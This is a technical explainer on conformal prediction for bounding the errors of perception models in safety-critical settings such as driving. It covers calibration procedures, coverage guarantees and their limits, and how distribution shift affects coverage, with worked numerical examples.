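# Conformal prediction for uncertainty in safety-critical perception

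## How conformal prediction turns past errors into an uncertainty bound

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error bound to the output of a trained model. Suppose a car's camera system detects a pedestrian and estimates the distance at 40 m. The braking software also needs a bound on how wrong that estimate may be. To get one, engineers collect examples where they know the true distance, measure the model's error on each, and take a margin from the sorted list of errors. The output becomes an interval, say 36.8 to 43.2 m, which contains the true distance at a rate the user picks beforehand, such as 90%. The method needs no formula for the distribution of the errors and no access to the model's inner workings, so it works with neural networks as well as simpler models.

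The idea goes back to a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013) attached a measure of confidence to the predictions of a support-vector machine (a type of classifier). In its general form, the early method refits the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which is impractical for a large network. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman published split conformal prediction, a version that fits the model only once. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls it the most widely used version today.

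### Why a confidence score is not enough

Object detectors already output a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each detected object, which looks like an uncertainty estimate. If the scores are well calibrated, in the sense of *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of the driving benchmark nuScenes, which counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within 2 m of a real object's centre. A pedestrian placed 10 cm from the true position and one placed 1.9 m away both count as correct, so the score estimates the chance that a detection is correct but not its error in metres.

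The scores are often unreliable even as estimates of whether a detection is correct. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe modern 3D detectors as poorly calibrated and overconfident, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites findings that neural detectors are "inherently miscalibrated" on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Engineers can also train a network to output a standard deviation in metres alongside the distance. Standard detectors lack this output, as Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. The training usually assumes that errors follow a Gaussian curve. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this assumption is usually false, so the estimated deviation may be unreliable even with unlimited training data. Conformal prediction can still use the estimate because it first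 checks it against measured errors.

### The split conformal procedure

Conformal prediction starts with a trained model f, a tolerated miss rate α (the miscoverage level) and a nonconformity score s(x, y). Setting α = 0.1 targets 90% coverage. The score grows as the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x less well. When the model predicts a distance, the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f(x)| in metres.

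1. Train the model and freeze it, keeping n labelled examples out of training. These examples form the calibration set.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true answer, which gives n numbers s₁, …, sₙ.
3. Sort them and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For a new input x, output every candidate answer y whose score s(x, y) is no larger than q.

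With the absolute error as the score, the fourth step gives the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

In an invented calibration set of 19 pedestrians, the camera's distance errors, sorted, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.2 and 5.6 m. With α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. The 18th smallest error is 3.2 m, so a prediction of 40 m becomes an interval from 36.8 to 43.2 m. The interval would be the same if the largest error were 56 m instead of 5.6 m, because the procedure controls how often the true distance falls outside the interval, not how far outside it falls.

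A calibration set can be too small for the chosen coverage level. With eight examples and α = 0.1, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so q is infinite and the output contains every possible answer, which meets the coverage guarantee but is useless in practice. A finite margin requires α ≥ 1/(n+1), which means at least nine examples for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

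### Why the interval contains the truth at the chosen rate

The proof assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that once the collection of values is known, their order is a random shuffle. A calibration set recorded by day and a pedestrian encountered at night would not normally meet this condition, because swapping the pedestrian with a daytime example would change the joint distribution.

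Now add the new case to the n calibration cases, and let sₙ₊₁ be the score of its true answer. Nobody knows this number at prediction time, but it exists. By the fourth step, the output contains the true answer exactly when sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Because training ended before anyone touched these examples, the same fixed function produces all n+1 scores, and the scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n+1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its own rank is at most k, and the probability of that is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this gives

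P(true answer in the set) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the pedestrian example, the new error can fall into any of 20 positions relative to the 19 old ones, and 18 of those positions lie inside the margin, so coverage is exactly 90%. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so in general coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise coverage, but they remove this upper limit.

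The formula uses n+1 because the new case is counted along with the n calibration cases. With 20 calibration errors there are 21 cases, so 90% coverage requires the 19th smallest error. Taking the 18th, because 18 is 90% of 20, would give coverage of only 18/21, or about 86%.

The proof holds however poor the model is. If the camera's distance estimates are poor, the calibration errors are large, so q is large and the interval is still wide enough to reach the target rate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even scores made of pure random noise yield valid sets, which are random selections of answers large enough to include the right one at the required rate. The model and the score determine how useful the sets are, because validity comes from the ranking. The rate is also marginal, meaning an average over all cases and all draws of the calibration set, so it can hide a lower rate for a particular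 group such as distant pedestrians.

The proof also does not involve the model's training data. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, that the calibration data have to match the test data but may differ from the training data. A team can take a detector that somebody else trained on street scenes and calibrate it on a few hundred labelled images from its own application.

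### Three scores for a measured quantity

Any score gives the same coverage guarantee, but the score determines the shape and width of the intervals. Using the absolute error as the score gives every prediction the same margin. In the example above, a pedestrian at 5 m would also get ±3.2 m, which is probably far too much, while one at 80 m might need more. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) calls this fixed width a major limitation of the standard procedure.

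One remedy is to divide the error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be for inputs of this kind. If σ(x) is that estimated spread, the score is |y − f(x)| / σ(x) and the interval is f(x) ± q·σ(x). Suppose that q comes out at 1.8. A near pedestrian with an estimated spread of 0.5 m gets a margin of 0.9 m, and a far one with a spread of 2 m gets 3.6 m. The spread only has to be right in proportion. If a network underestimates it by half everywhere, all the calibration scores double, q doubles with them, and the intervals stay as they were. If the network misjudges which cases are hard, no single factor q can repair that, and the margins go to the wrong places. Ries and colleagues obtain σ(x) from a detector that learns a variance for each box coordinate during training, which costs no extra runs of the network. (A whole bounding box needs a further step, since its four coordinates have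 to be covered together.)

Both scores produce symmetric intervals, and errors are not always symmetric; a camera may overestimate long distances more than it underestimates them. Conformalized quantile regression, the method of Romano and colleagues, drops the single central estimate. It trains a model to output two values directly, for instance the 5% and the 95% quantile of the distance given the image. The training uses a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile, an output one metre too low costs 19 times as much as an output one metre too high, which pushes the output up until about 95% of true values lie below it. On new data the resulting band often misses its target, and in the experiments of Romano and colleagues the bands from neural networks could fall well short of it. A conformal step therefore corrects the band. With lower and upper estimates l(x) and u(x), the score is

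s(x, y) = max{ l(x) − y, y − u(x) },

the signed distance from the true value to the nearer edge of the band. If the band runs from 37 to 45 m and the pedestrian stands at 46.5 m, the score is 1.5. If the pedestrian stands at 40 m, the score is −3, because the truth lies 3 m inside the nearer edge. The final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. A positive q widens a band that was too narrow, and a negative q shrinks one that was too cautious.

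Romano and colleagues compared all three approaches in a simulation where the scatter of the data varied strongly with the input. Each approach covered between 91% and 92% of test points against a target of 90%, but the average interval length was 2.91 with the absolute error, 2.86 with the scaled error and 1.99 with quantile regression. Interval width can therefore depend heavily on the score even when coverage is practically equal. The data were synthetic and contained outliers, which favours quantiles, so the gap may not be the same size for cameras.

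### Sets of labels

When the task is to classify an object, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or pole, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels. The classifier assigns each class a probability, and the simplest score is one minus the probability of the true class. After calibration, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q = 0.85, the cut-off is 0.15, and an object with probabilities of 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist and 0.08 for pole gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. The set typically contains one label for a clear image and several for a blurred one, so its size indicates how uncertain the classification is.

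Angelopoulos and Bates report that this score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, ranks the classes from most to least probable and computes the score by adding up the probabilities up to and including the true class. For the object above, a true label of cyclist would score 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92. Ries and colleagues use a variant that penalizes long lists to keep the sets short.

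### Conformal risk control

Counting hits and misses is too coarse for some tasks. A model that outlines a tumour in an image pixel by pixel will almost never capture every pixel, so what matters is the share of the tumour it leaves out. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to bound the average of such a loss.

The output now depends on a setting λ that makes it more cautious as it rises. For the tumour, the system might mark every pixel whose estimated probability is at least 1 − λ, so that a larger λ marks more pixels. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i, R̂ₙ(λ) the mean of the n calibration losses, and B the largest value the loss can take. The procedure picks

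λ̂ = inf { λ : (n/(n+1)) · R̂ₙ(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α },

the smallest λ that satisfies the inequality, and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. This holds if the examples are exchangeable, the loss is bounded by B and never increases as λ grows, and the most cautious setting brings the loss of every example down to α or less. (The loss must also be right-continuous in λ, a technical condition that lets the smallest λ itself meet the bound.) Marking the whole image as tumour misses nothing, so the example qualifies.

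The term B/(n+1) serves the same purpose as the extra 1 in the ranking rule. Andéol and colleagues explain it as a worst-case allowance for the one unseen loss. With n = 2,500 calibration images, α = 0.05 and a maximum loss of 1, the mean calibration loss can be at most (0.05 × 2,501 − 1)/2,500, or about 0.0496. With 100 images the limit drops to 0.0405, and with 19 it is zero.

The allowance can be justified by comparing the formula with an analyst who also knows the new case's loss and picks the smallest λ at which the mean of all n+1 losses is at most α. The formula assumes the maximum possible loss for the new case, so its λ is never smaller than the analyst's. A larger λ cannot raise the loss, so the new case's loss is no higher under the formula than under the analyst's choice. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases, so its expected loss under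 the analyst's choice is the mean of their losses. That mean is at most α, so the expected loss under the formula is also at most α.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. For the 19 pedestrians and α = 0.1, the inequality allows at most one calibration error above the margin, so the margin is again the 18th smallest error. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a graded loss on photographs from the COCO collection, in which a model had to list all the objects present out of 80 classes. They set the tolerated share of missed classes to 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits with 4,000 calibration images each, the share averaged 0.0996, so the procedure was barely more cautious than required. However, an average doesn't show how the losses are distributed, and a mean loss of 5% could come from missing a twentieth of every tumour or from missing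 one tumour in twenty entirely.

The requirement that the loss never rise with λ excludes some natural targets, such as the error rate among only those answers that pass a confidence cut-off, which can go up or down as the cut-off moves. Without the requirement, the guarantee can fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose. Their repair replaces each loss at λ with the highest value it takes at λ or any larger setting. This restores the guarantee but makes the output very cautious unless the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with applying the same correction to the average loss curve. That gives a lower curve, but its rule compares the curve directly with α and omits the allowance for the unseen case. *Conformal Risk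 Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, so the guarantee depends on how much the result changes when the procedure sets λ from n cases instead of n+1. For monotone losses, this instability does not weaken the guarantee, which is the same as the original.

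## What the theory guarantees when conditions stay the same

### What the 90% averages over

Marginal coverage of 90% is an average over the cases a system may meet (which pedestrian, at what distance, in what light) and over random draws of the calibration set. A deployed car uses one calibration set and meets particular pedestrians, so its coverage can be below 90% for either reason.

Suppose that 5% of the objects a car meets are pedestrians at night, and that the intervals contain the true distance for only half of them. Total coverage can still be 90% if the intervals contain the true distance for about 92.1% of the other objects, because 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.921 ≈ 0.90. A test that measures only total coverage would not reveal the problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor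 gives each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients but for nobody under 25, as long as patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the total.

Average coverage limits how common poor coverage can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that for any share δ, at least 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of 1 − α/δ or more. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at most 20% of inputs can have coverage below one half, because a larger group with a miss rate above one half would by itself produce more than 10% misses. At δ = 0.1 the bound drops to zero, so a tenth of inputs may have no coverage.

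A sharper version of the bound uses the variance V of coverage across inputs and replaces 1 − α/δ with 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ). If coverage varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 70% or more. V is hard to measure because most inputs occur only once. Colombo estimates the coverage at an input from the hits and misses of its nearest neighbours. On four data sets with α = 0.05, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. But with a few hundred examples, this method uses only five neighbours. The average of five independent trials with a 95% success rate has a variance of 0.0095 by chance alone, so much of the measured variance may be noise.

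### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

Ideally, coverage would be 90% at every input, which is the strictest form of conditional coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman showing that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data distribution. The result applies at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which includes practically every camera image if pixel values are continuous. At these inputs, if the output is a measured quantity such as a distance, a method with this guarantee must produce a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, the target coverage. In classification, it must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, however badly the label fits. With 80 classes and 90% coverage, the set would contain at least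 72 labels on average.

The proof compares two situations that cannot be distinguished from the calibration data. If a kind of image turns up once in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 images has a 99.9% chance of containing none. In the first situation, the camera's errors on these rare images are as small as on all others. In the second, otherwise identical situation, their true distances are equally likely to lie anywhere within 100 km. The calibration sets look the same in both situations, so the intervals are the same too. Covering 90% of the rare images in the second situation requires intervals that average 90 km on those images, so the intervals must be about that long in the first situation as well. The 100 km was arbitrary and could be made larger, so no finite length is enough. For a sensor with a known range of 200 m, the same argument gives intervals of about 180 m. When inputs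 vary continuously, almost every image belongs to some group this rare.

The second world matters, even though nobody expects it to exist, because a distribution-free guarantee has to hold there too. Barber and colleagues note that methods can approach 90% coverage at every input as the data grow if the relation between image and distance changes smoothly from one image to similar ones. But calibration data can't confirm smoothness for images they don't contain. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals around the conditional mean or median, so asking for less than a full prediction interval doesn't avoid the problem.

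Barber and colleagues then relaxed the requirement to 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to calibrate for 99.5% marginal coverage. At most 0.5% of all cases are then missed, so even if every miss falls in one subgroup of 10%, the miss rate there is at most 5%. The intervals are much wider than ordinary 95% intervals, but according to the paper's main theorem, no method that covers all such subgroups can do meaningfully better.

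The difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every subgroup. If it only has to hold for a limited collection of subgroups, the intervals can be much narrower, provided the collection is simple enough for the amount of data. One natural choice is the set of all neighbourhoods of similar inputs. For inputs described by d numbers, Barber and colleagues prove that this collection is still too complex when d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of calibration examples. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 307,200 numbers, so if similarity means closeness in pixel values, even 150,000 calibration images are too few to improve on the crude solution.

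### Separate calibration for classes and groups

Engineers can instead name a few groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. For a property of the input, such as day or night, they sort the calibration examples into groups, compute a margin q within each, and apply the q of the new case's group. Examples within a group are still exchangeable, so the ranking proof gives 90% coverage in each group.

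The method needs a small change for classes because the true class is unknown at prediction time. Each candidate label is tested against the threshold for its own class. "Pedestrian" enters the set if its score is no larger than the threshold from calibration pedestrians, and "cyclist" enters if its score is no larger than the threshold from calibration cyclists. Bands of true distance can work the same way, with each candidate distance tested against the margin for its own band. Vovk's theorem allows this because an example's category may depend on the answer as well as the input.

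Vovk tested class-wise calibration on 4,601 ordinary and spam emails, using 999 for calibration and an error target of 5%. Over eight random splits, a single threshold for both classes gave an average error of 3.6% on ordinary email and 9.1% on spam. With separate thresholds, both averages were close to 5.1%. The share of messages that received both labels, and hence no decision, rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Separate calibration also permits a different error target α for each class, which suits a spam filter because losing a real message does more harm than letting spam through.

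A separate guarantee for each group requires more calibration data. A group that makes up 5% of the data has only about 50 of 1,000 calibration examples drawn at random, and Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100. Giving that group 1,000 examples would take a random sample of about 20,000. Engineers can also collect extra examples of the rare group. This changes the mix of groups in the calibration set, but the guarantee within each group still holds as long as the extra examples are typical of their group.

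A further difficulty in object detection is that the margin depends on the object's class, which the detector may get wrong. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) therefore start with a set of labels that contains the true class 99% of the time, which they use to choose the box margins. By their calculation, the two rates multiply, so a 90% target for the boxes becomes 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, for label and box together. The guarantee covers only objects that the detector has found.

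Groups can overlap. A distant pedestrian at night belongs to three of them, and each may have a different margin. Barber and colleagues use the largest margin of any group the case belongs to, with a small correction to the rank. The guarantee then holds for every listed group, but intervals are wide wherever one of the groups is difficult. An unlisted group, such as wheelchair users, still has only the marginal guarantee.

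### Coverage with one fixed calibration set

Even without groups, a deployed system's actual coverage is rarely exactly 90%. Once the margin is set, coverage is the share of all future cases whose error lies within it, which depends on which errors happened to fall into the calibration set. If the examples are independent and no scores tie, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. This is the distribution of the (n + 1 − l)-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and it applies because each calibration error is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the error distribution.

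For α = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points at n = 100 and about 1 point at n = 1,000. With the 19 pedestrians in the earlier example, it is 6.5 points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that with few examples, coverage may be closer to 85% when the target is 90%. At n = 100, about one calibration set in 18 gives coverage of 85% or less.

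Engineers can allow for this variation by setting a stricter threshold. The aim is then a guarantee with two parameters: with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the miss rate of the deployed system is at most α. (Here δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky calibration set.) Vovk shows that it is enough to calibrate at the lower level

α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.2%, so the margin is the 949th smallest error instead of the 901st. The formula is simple but cautious. Vovk also gives an exact calculation, based on the binomial distribution, which sets the margin at the 922nd smallest error. With n = 100, the formula gives an unusable negative number, while the exact calculation gives the 97th smallest error instead of the 91st. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this correction to obstacle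 detection on a walking robot, with δ = 0.01.

The two-parameter guarantee requires independent examples, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that the marginal guarantee needs. Like the marginal guarantee, it averages over inputs, so it does not ensure coverage for pedestrians at night unless the method is calibrated separately on them.

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, is another way to use scarce data because it needs no separate calibration set. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu made its repeated refitting practical for image classification by discarding unlikely labels with a fast conformal step and refitting only a small final layer for the remaining labels. They report more stable coverage than with split conformal prediction, and the method adds about 30 ms per image on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The two steps split the allowed miss rate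 α, with 0.5% going to the filtering step and the rest to the refitting step.

### The smallest useful calibration set

A finite margin requires α ≥ 1/(n+1), or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 calibration examples, and 1 in a million requires at least 999,999. For conformal risk control, Andéol and colleagues state the condition as α ≥ B/(n+1), where B is the maximum loss, so the same numbers apply when B = 1. With separate calibration, every group needs this many examples of its own.

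With a calibration set of the minimum size, the margin is the largest error in the set. For the 19 pedestrians and α = 0.05, it would be 5.6 m, and a single wrong label that turned 5.6 into 56 would make every interval ten times as wide. The minimum size also guarantees the miss rate only on average across calibration sets. With 999 examples and α = 0.001, the true miss rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 for about 37% of calibration sets, because that is how often none of the 999 examples falls among the worst thousandth of cases. Reducing this chance to 1% takes 4,603 examples, or about 4.6 million if the target miss rate is 1 in a million.

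Safety standards set targets in this range and below it. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four integrity levels. For a safety function that is rarely triggered, the strictest level allows an average of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 dangerous failures per demand. A conformal miss rate this low would require between 9,999 and 99,999 calibration examples, which a large project could label. For functions that run continuously, the strictest level allows between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million dangerous failures per hour. A camera that estimates ten distances a second produces 36,000 estimates an hour. If every miss were a dangerous failure, even the upper limit would require a miss rate of about 3 in 10 trillion per estimate and a calibration set of more than 3 trillion examples.

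Most misses are not dangerous failures. The true distance may lie 10 cm outside the interval, or another sensor may catch the error. Conformal prediction gives only the rate at which the truth falls outside the interval, so converting that into a rate of dangerous failures requires an analysis of the whole vehicle. At miss rates that calibration data can realistically support, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, conformal prediction can be one part of a safety argument but cannot meet the strictest targets alone.

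### What counts as one example

All these figures assume that the n examples are independent or at least exchangeable, which perception data seldom are. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contain 18,000 frames, all from the same drive and camera, and often from the same street in the same weather. If the system underestimates distances in one frame because of rain on the lens, it will probably do so in the next.

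Treating frames from the same drive as separate examples can reduce coverage below the requested level. In an extreme case, a team records ten drives of 1,000 frames each, and the distance error stays constant throughout each drive. If the team treats the 10,000 frames as separate examples and asks for 99% coverage, the rule selects the 9,901st smallest error, which belongs to the worst of the ten drives. A new drive has a smaller error with probability 10/11, so coverage on new drives is about 91%, not 99%. If the team instead counts each drive as one example, n is 10 and the margin for 99% is infinite, because ten drives are too few to guarantee that coverage with a finite margin.

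A random split of the frames hides this problem. When a team shuffles all 10,000 frames and sets some aside for testing, the test frames are exchangeable with the calibration frames, and measured coverage will be close to 99%. That result is correct only for further frames from the same ten drives. Vovk makes a related point about the spam experiment, where shuffling the messages ensured exchangeability but not necessarily independence.

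Objects in one image also share their light, weather and camera position. Timans and colleagues still count every object as a separate example, so one street scene can supply many. Andéol and colleagues count images, which they assume to be independent. The choice affects both the size of n and the meaning of the guarantee. If every image contains ten objects and the system misplaces exactly one of them, coverage is 90% by object but 0% by image. The rate by image is the relevant one for a planner that has to steer around all ten objects.

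Pixels are an even stronger case, because a depth image of 640 by 480 pixels yields 307,200 errors from one scene. With 90% coverage per pixel, the true depth may lie outside the interval at about 30,000 pixels, and all of them may belong to one vehicle. Intervals for single pixels also do not constrain the surface between pixels. *Sharp First-Hit Identification from Finite Depth Samples* (Hasani Balyani, Movahhedrad and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a smooth surface that has a depth of exactly 1 at every measured pixel, yet a ray from another viewpoint first meets it at a depth of 1.659. The analysis is geometric and does not involve conformal prediction, but it means that even perfect intervals at every pixel would not show where a surface lies from a new viewpoint without a known limit on how steeply depth can change between pixels.

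The remedy is to calibrate by the unit that repeats, whether drive, room or patient, with one score per unit. Dixit and colleagues use about 400 environments and record how far the predicted boxes in each must grow to contain every obstacle from all sampled robot positions. The guarantee then covers all those positions in a new environment at once, but the worst position in each environment sets its score, so the boxes grow more than the average error would require. A less strict option is conformal risk control, with the share of missed frames in a drive as the loss. A team can also pick one random frame from each drive, which keeps the ordinary guarantee for a random frame from a new drive but discards the rest of the calibration data.

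In all three cases, n is the number of units. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 drives or 999 patients, however many frames or scans each contributes. The units must also be comparable with those encountered in use. For example, a thousand summer drives through one city are not exchangeable with a winter drive.

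## What the theory offers when conditions change

### How more fog lowers coverage

Suppose a team calibrates a car's distance intervals on drives in which one image in ten shows fog. The intervals contain the true distance in 93% of cases in clear weather and 63% in fog, so total coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, as requested. The car then moves to a coastal town where half of all images show fog. The detector, the margin and the coverage in each kind of weather stay the same, but total coverage falls to 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 63% = 78%.

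The ranking proof fails here because new images are more likely than calibration images to show fog, so their errors tend to rank higher. With a fixed margin, the intervals are as narrow in the coastal town as they were before, so users see no sign that coverage has dropped.

This is a covariate shift, because the mix of images has changed but an image that indicated a pedestrian at 40 m still does. If someone knocked the camera out of position, the same image would correspond to a different distance, and correcting only for the mix of images would not help.

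Separate margins for clear weather and fog would solve this problem, because total coverage would then be 90% whatever the mix. But visibility varies continuously, and darkness, rain and dirt on the lens may vary with it, so setting a margin for each combination would soon divide the calibration set into groups that are too small.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, keep the calibration set whole and count some cases more than others. The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio

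w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_calibration(x),

the factor by which such inputs are more common in deployment than in calibration. For a new input x, calibration case i receives the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new case receives the rest, which is w(x) divided by the same sum. The margin q is the weighted quantile, meaning the smallest calibration score at which the cases with scores up to q hold a total share of at least 1 − α. If all the calibration cases together hold less than that, q is infinite. With equal weights, every share is 1/(n+1) and the ordinary rule returns.

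The justification resembles the ranking proof. Suppose we know all n+1 cases but not which one is new. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, a case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, because an input that is more common in deployment is more likely to have come from there. Each case's share equals this chance, so the new error is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

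In the coastal town, a fog image has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a clear one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Among 1,000 calibration cases, the 100 from fog now count as much as the 900 from clear weather. The margin grows until coverage averages 90% over the new mix, perhaps with 97% in clear weather and 83% in fog. The guarantee is still marginal, so coverage in fog can remain below 90%.

Weighting also makes the result less stable, since half of the total weight now rests on 100 cases. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

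(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²),

which gives 1,000² / 2,778 = 360 for the fog example. The coverage of a deployed system would then vary from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, instead of 0.9. In their own experiment, the spread closely matched that of unweighted conformal prediction with the reduced number of cases.

### Missing fog and wrong weights

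The theorem requires that every kind of input found in deployment could also have occurred in calibration. If the team calibrates only in clear weather, the weight of a fog image is 0.5/0, which is undefined, and reweighting clear-weather errors cannot replace the missing fog errors.

Rare conditions cause a milder version of the same problem. If fog makes up one in 1,000 calibration images, about 37% of calibration sets with 1,000 images contain none. With such a set, a new fog image in the coastal town has a weight of 500, about as much as all the calibration images together. Its error is unknown and has half of the total weight, so q is infinite for any target above about 50%. The output is valid but useless, and the team gets this warning only if it knows the true weights.

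The weights usually have to be estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires images from the new conditions but not their true distances. If the classifier gives an image the probability p̂ of coming from deployment, its weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). Any constant factor in the weights cancels when they are normalised. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input variables, after making some inputs more common in the test data. Against a target of 90%, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

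This was an easy case because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, models. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a data point a probability of 1 of coming from deployment. This made the point's weight infinite, so the experimenters capped the forest's probabilities at 0.99. Such extreme probabilities are likely to be common with camera images. A classifier can identify a new town by its road signs, which may have nothing to do with distance errors, and then assign huge weights to a few images.

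Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate weights for the recorded trajectories of moving systems. They describe each trajectory by p numbers, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data and in the deployment data, and raise the ratio of the two distances to the power p. An error in the ratio therefore grows quickly with p. If p is 64, a ratio 10% too high makes the weight about 450 times too large. Wang and colleagues limit the weights to a fixed range and monitor the effective sample size, but the coverage theorem applies to the true weights, not the limited ones.

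Smaller mistakes also reduce coverage. Suppose the team believes fog makes up 20% of images in the coastal town when the true figure is 50%. It might set a margin that covers 95% of clear cases and 70% of fog cases. Coverage would be 90% for the mix it expected, but 82.5% in the town.

Estimating the weights is much easier when the shift has a single known cause. Tibshirani and colleagues discuss a low-dimensional variable, such as a person's ancestry, that influences a high-dimensional input, such as genetic measurements. If only the distribution of that variable changes, the ratio of its new distribution to its old one gives the weights. Fog could be such a variable, in which case the team would need only the share of foggy images in each place. But the foggy images would have to be of the same kind in both places, and sea fog at night may not resemble morning fog on a motorway.

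*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the weights by placing a lower and an upper limit on each one and using the least favourable combination. The method outputs a band of possible probability distributions for the answer, but the same calculation works for a margin, with small errors given their lowest weights and large errors their highest. If every weight may be off by 20% in either direction, the cases within the margin must hold about 93.1% of the estimated weight to be sure of holding 90% of the true weight, ignoring the small share of the new case. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the limits, so the team still needs a reliable way to find them. In the paper's synthetic example, the bands narrowed as the amount of data grew.

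All these weights also assume that the deployment distribution does not depend on the calibration data. This assumption may fail when a car's own intervals influence where it drives. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) relaxes it.

### When the mix of classes changes

How often each class occurs can also change. Near a school, pedestrians might make up 30% of objects instead of 10%, but look the same as they do elsewhere. This is called label shift, and Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the weighted method for it to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

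The weight now depends on the class and equals the class's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. Pedestrians in the calibration set get a weight of 3, and all other objects get 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The class of the new object is unknown, so the procedure tests each candidate label using that label's weight in place of w(x). "Pedestrian" is included in the prediction set if its score is within the weighted quantile computed with a weight of 3 for the new object, and "cyclist" is included if its score is within the quantile computed with 0.78.

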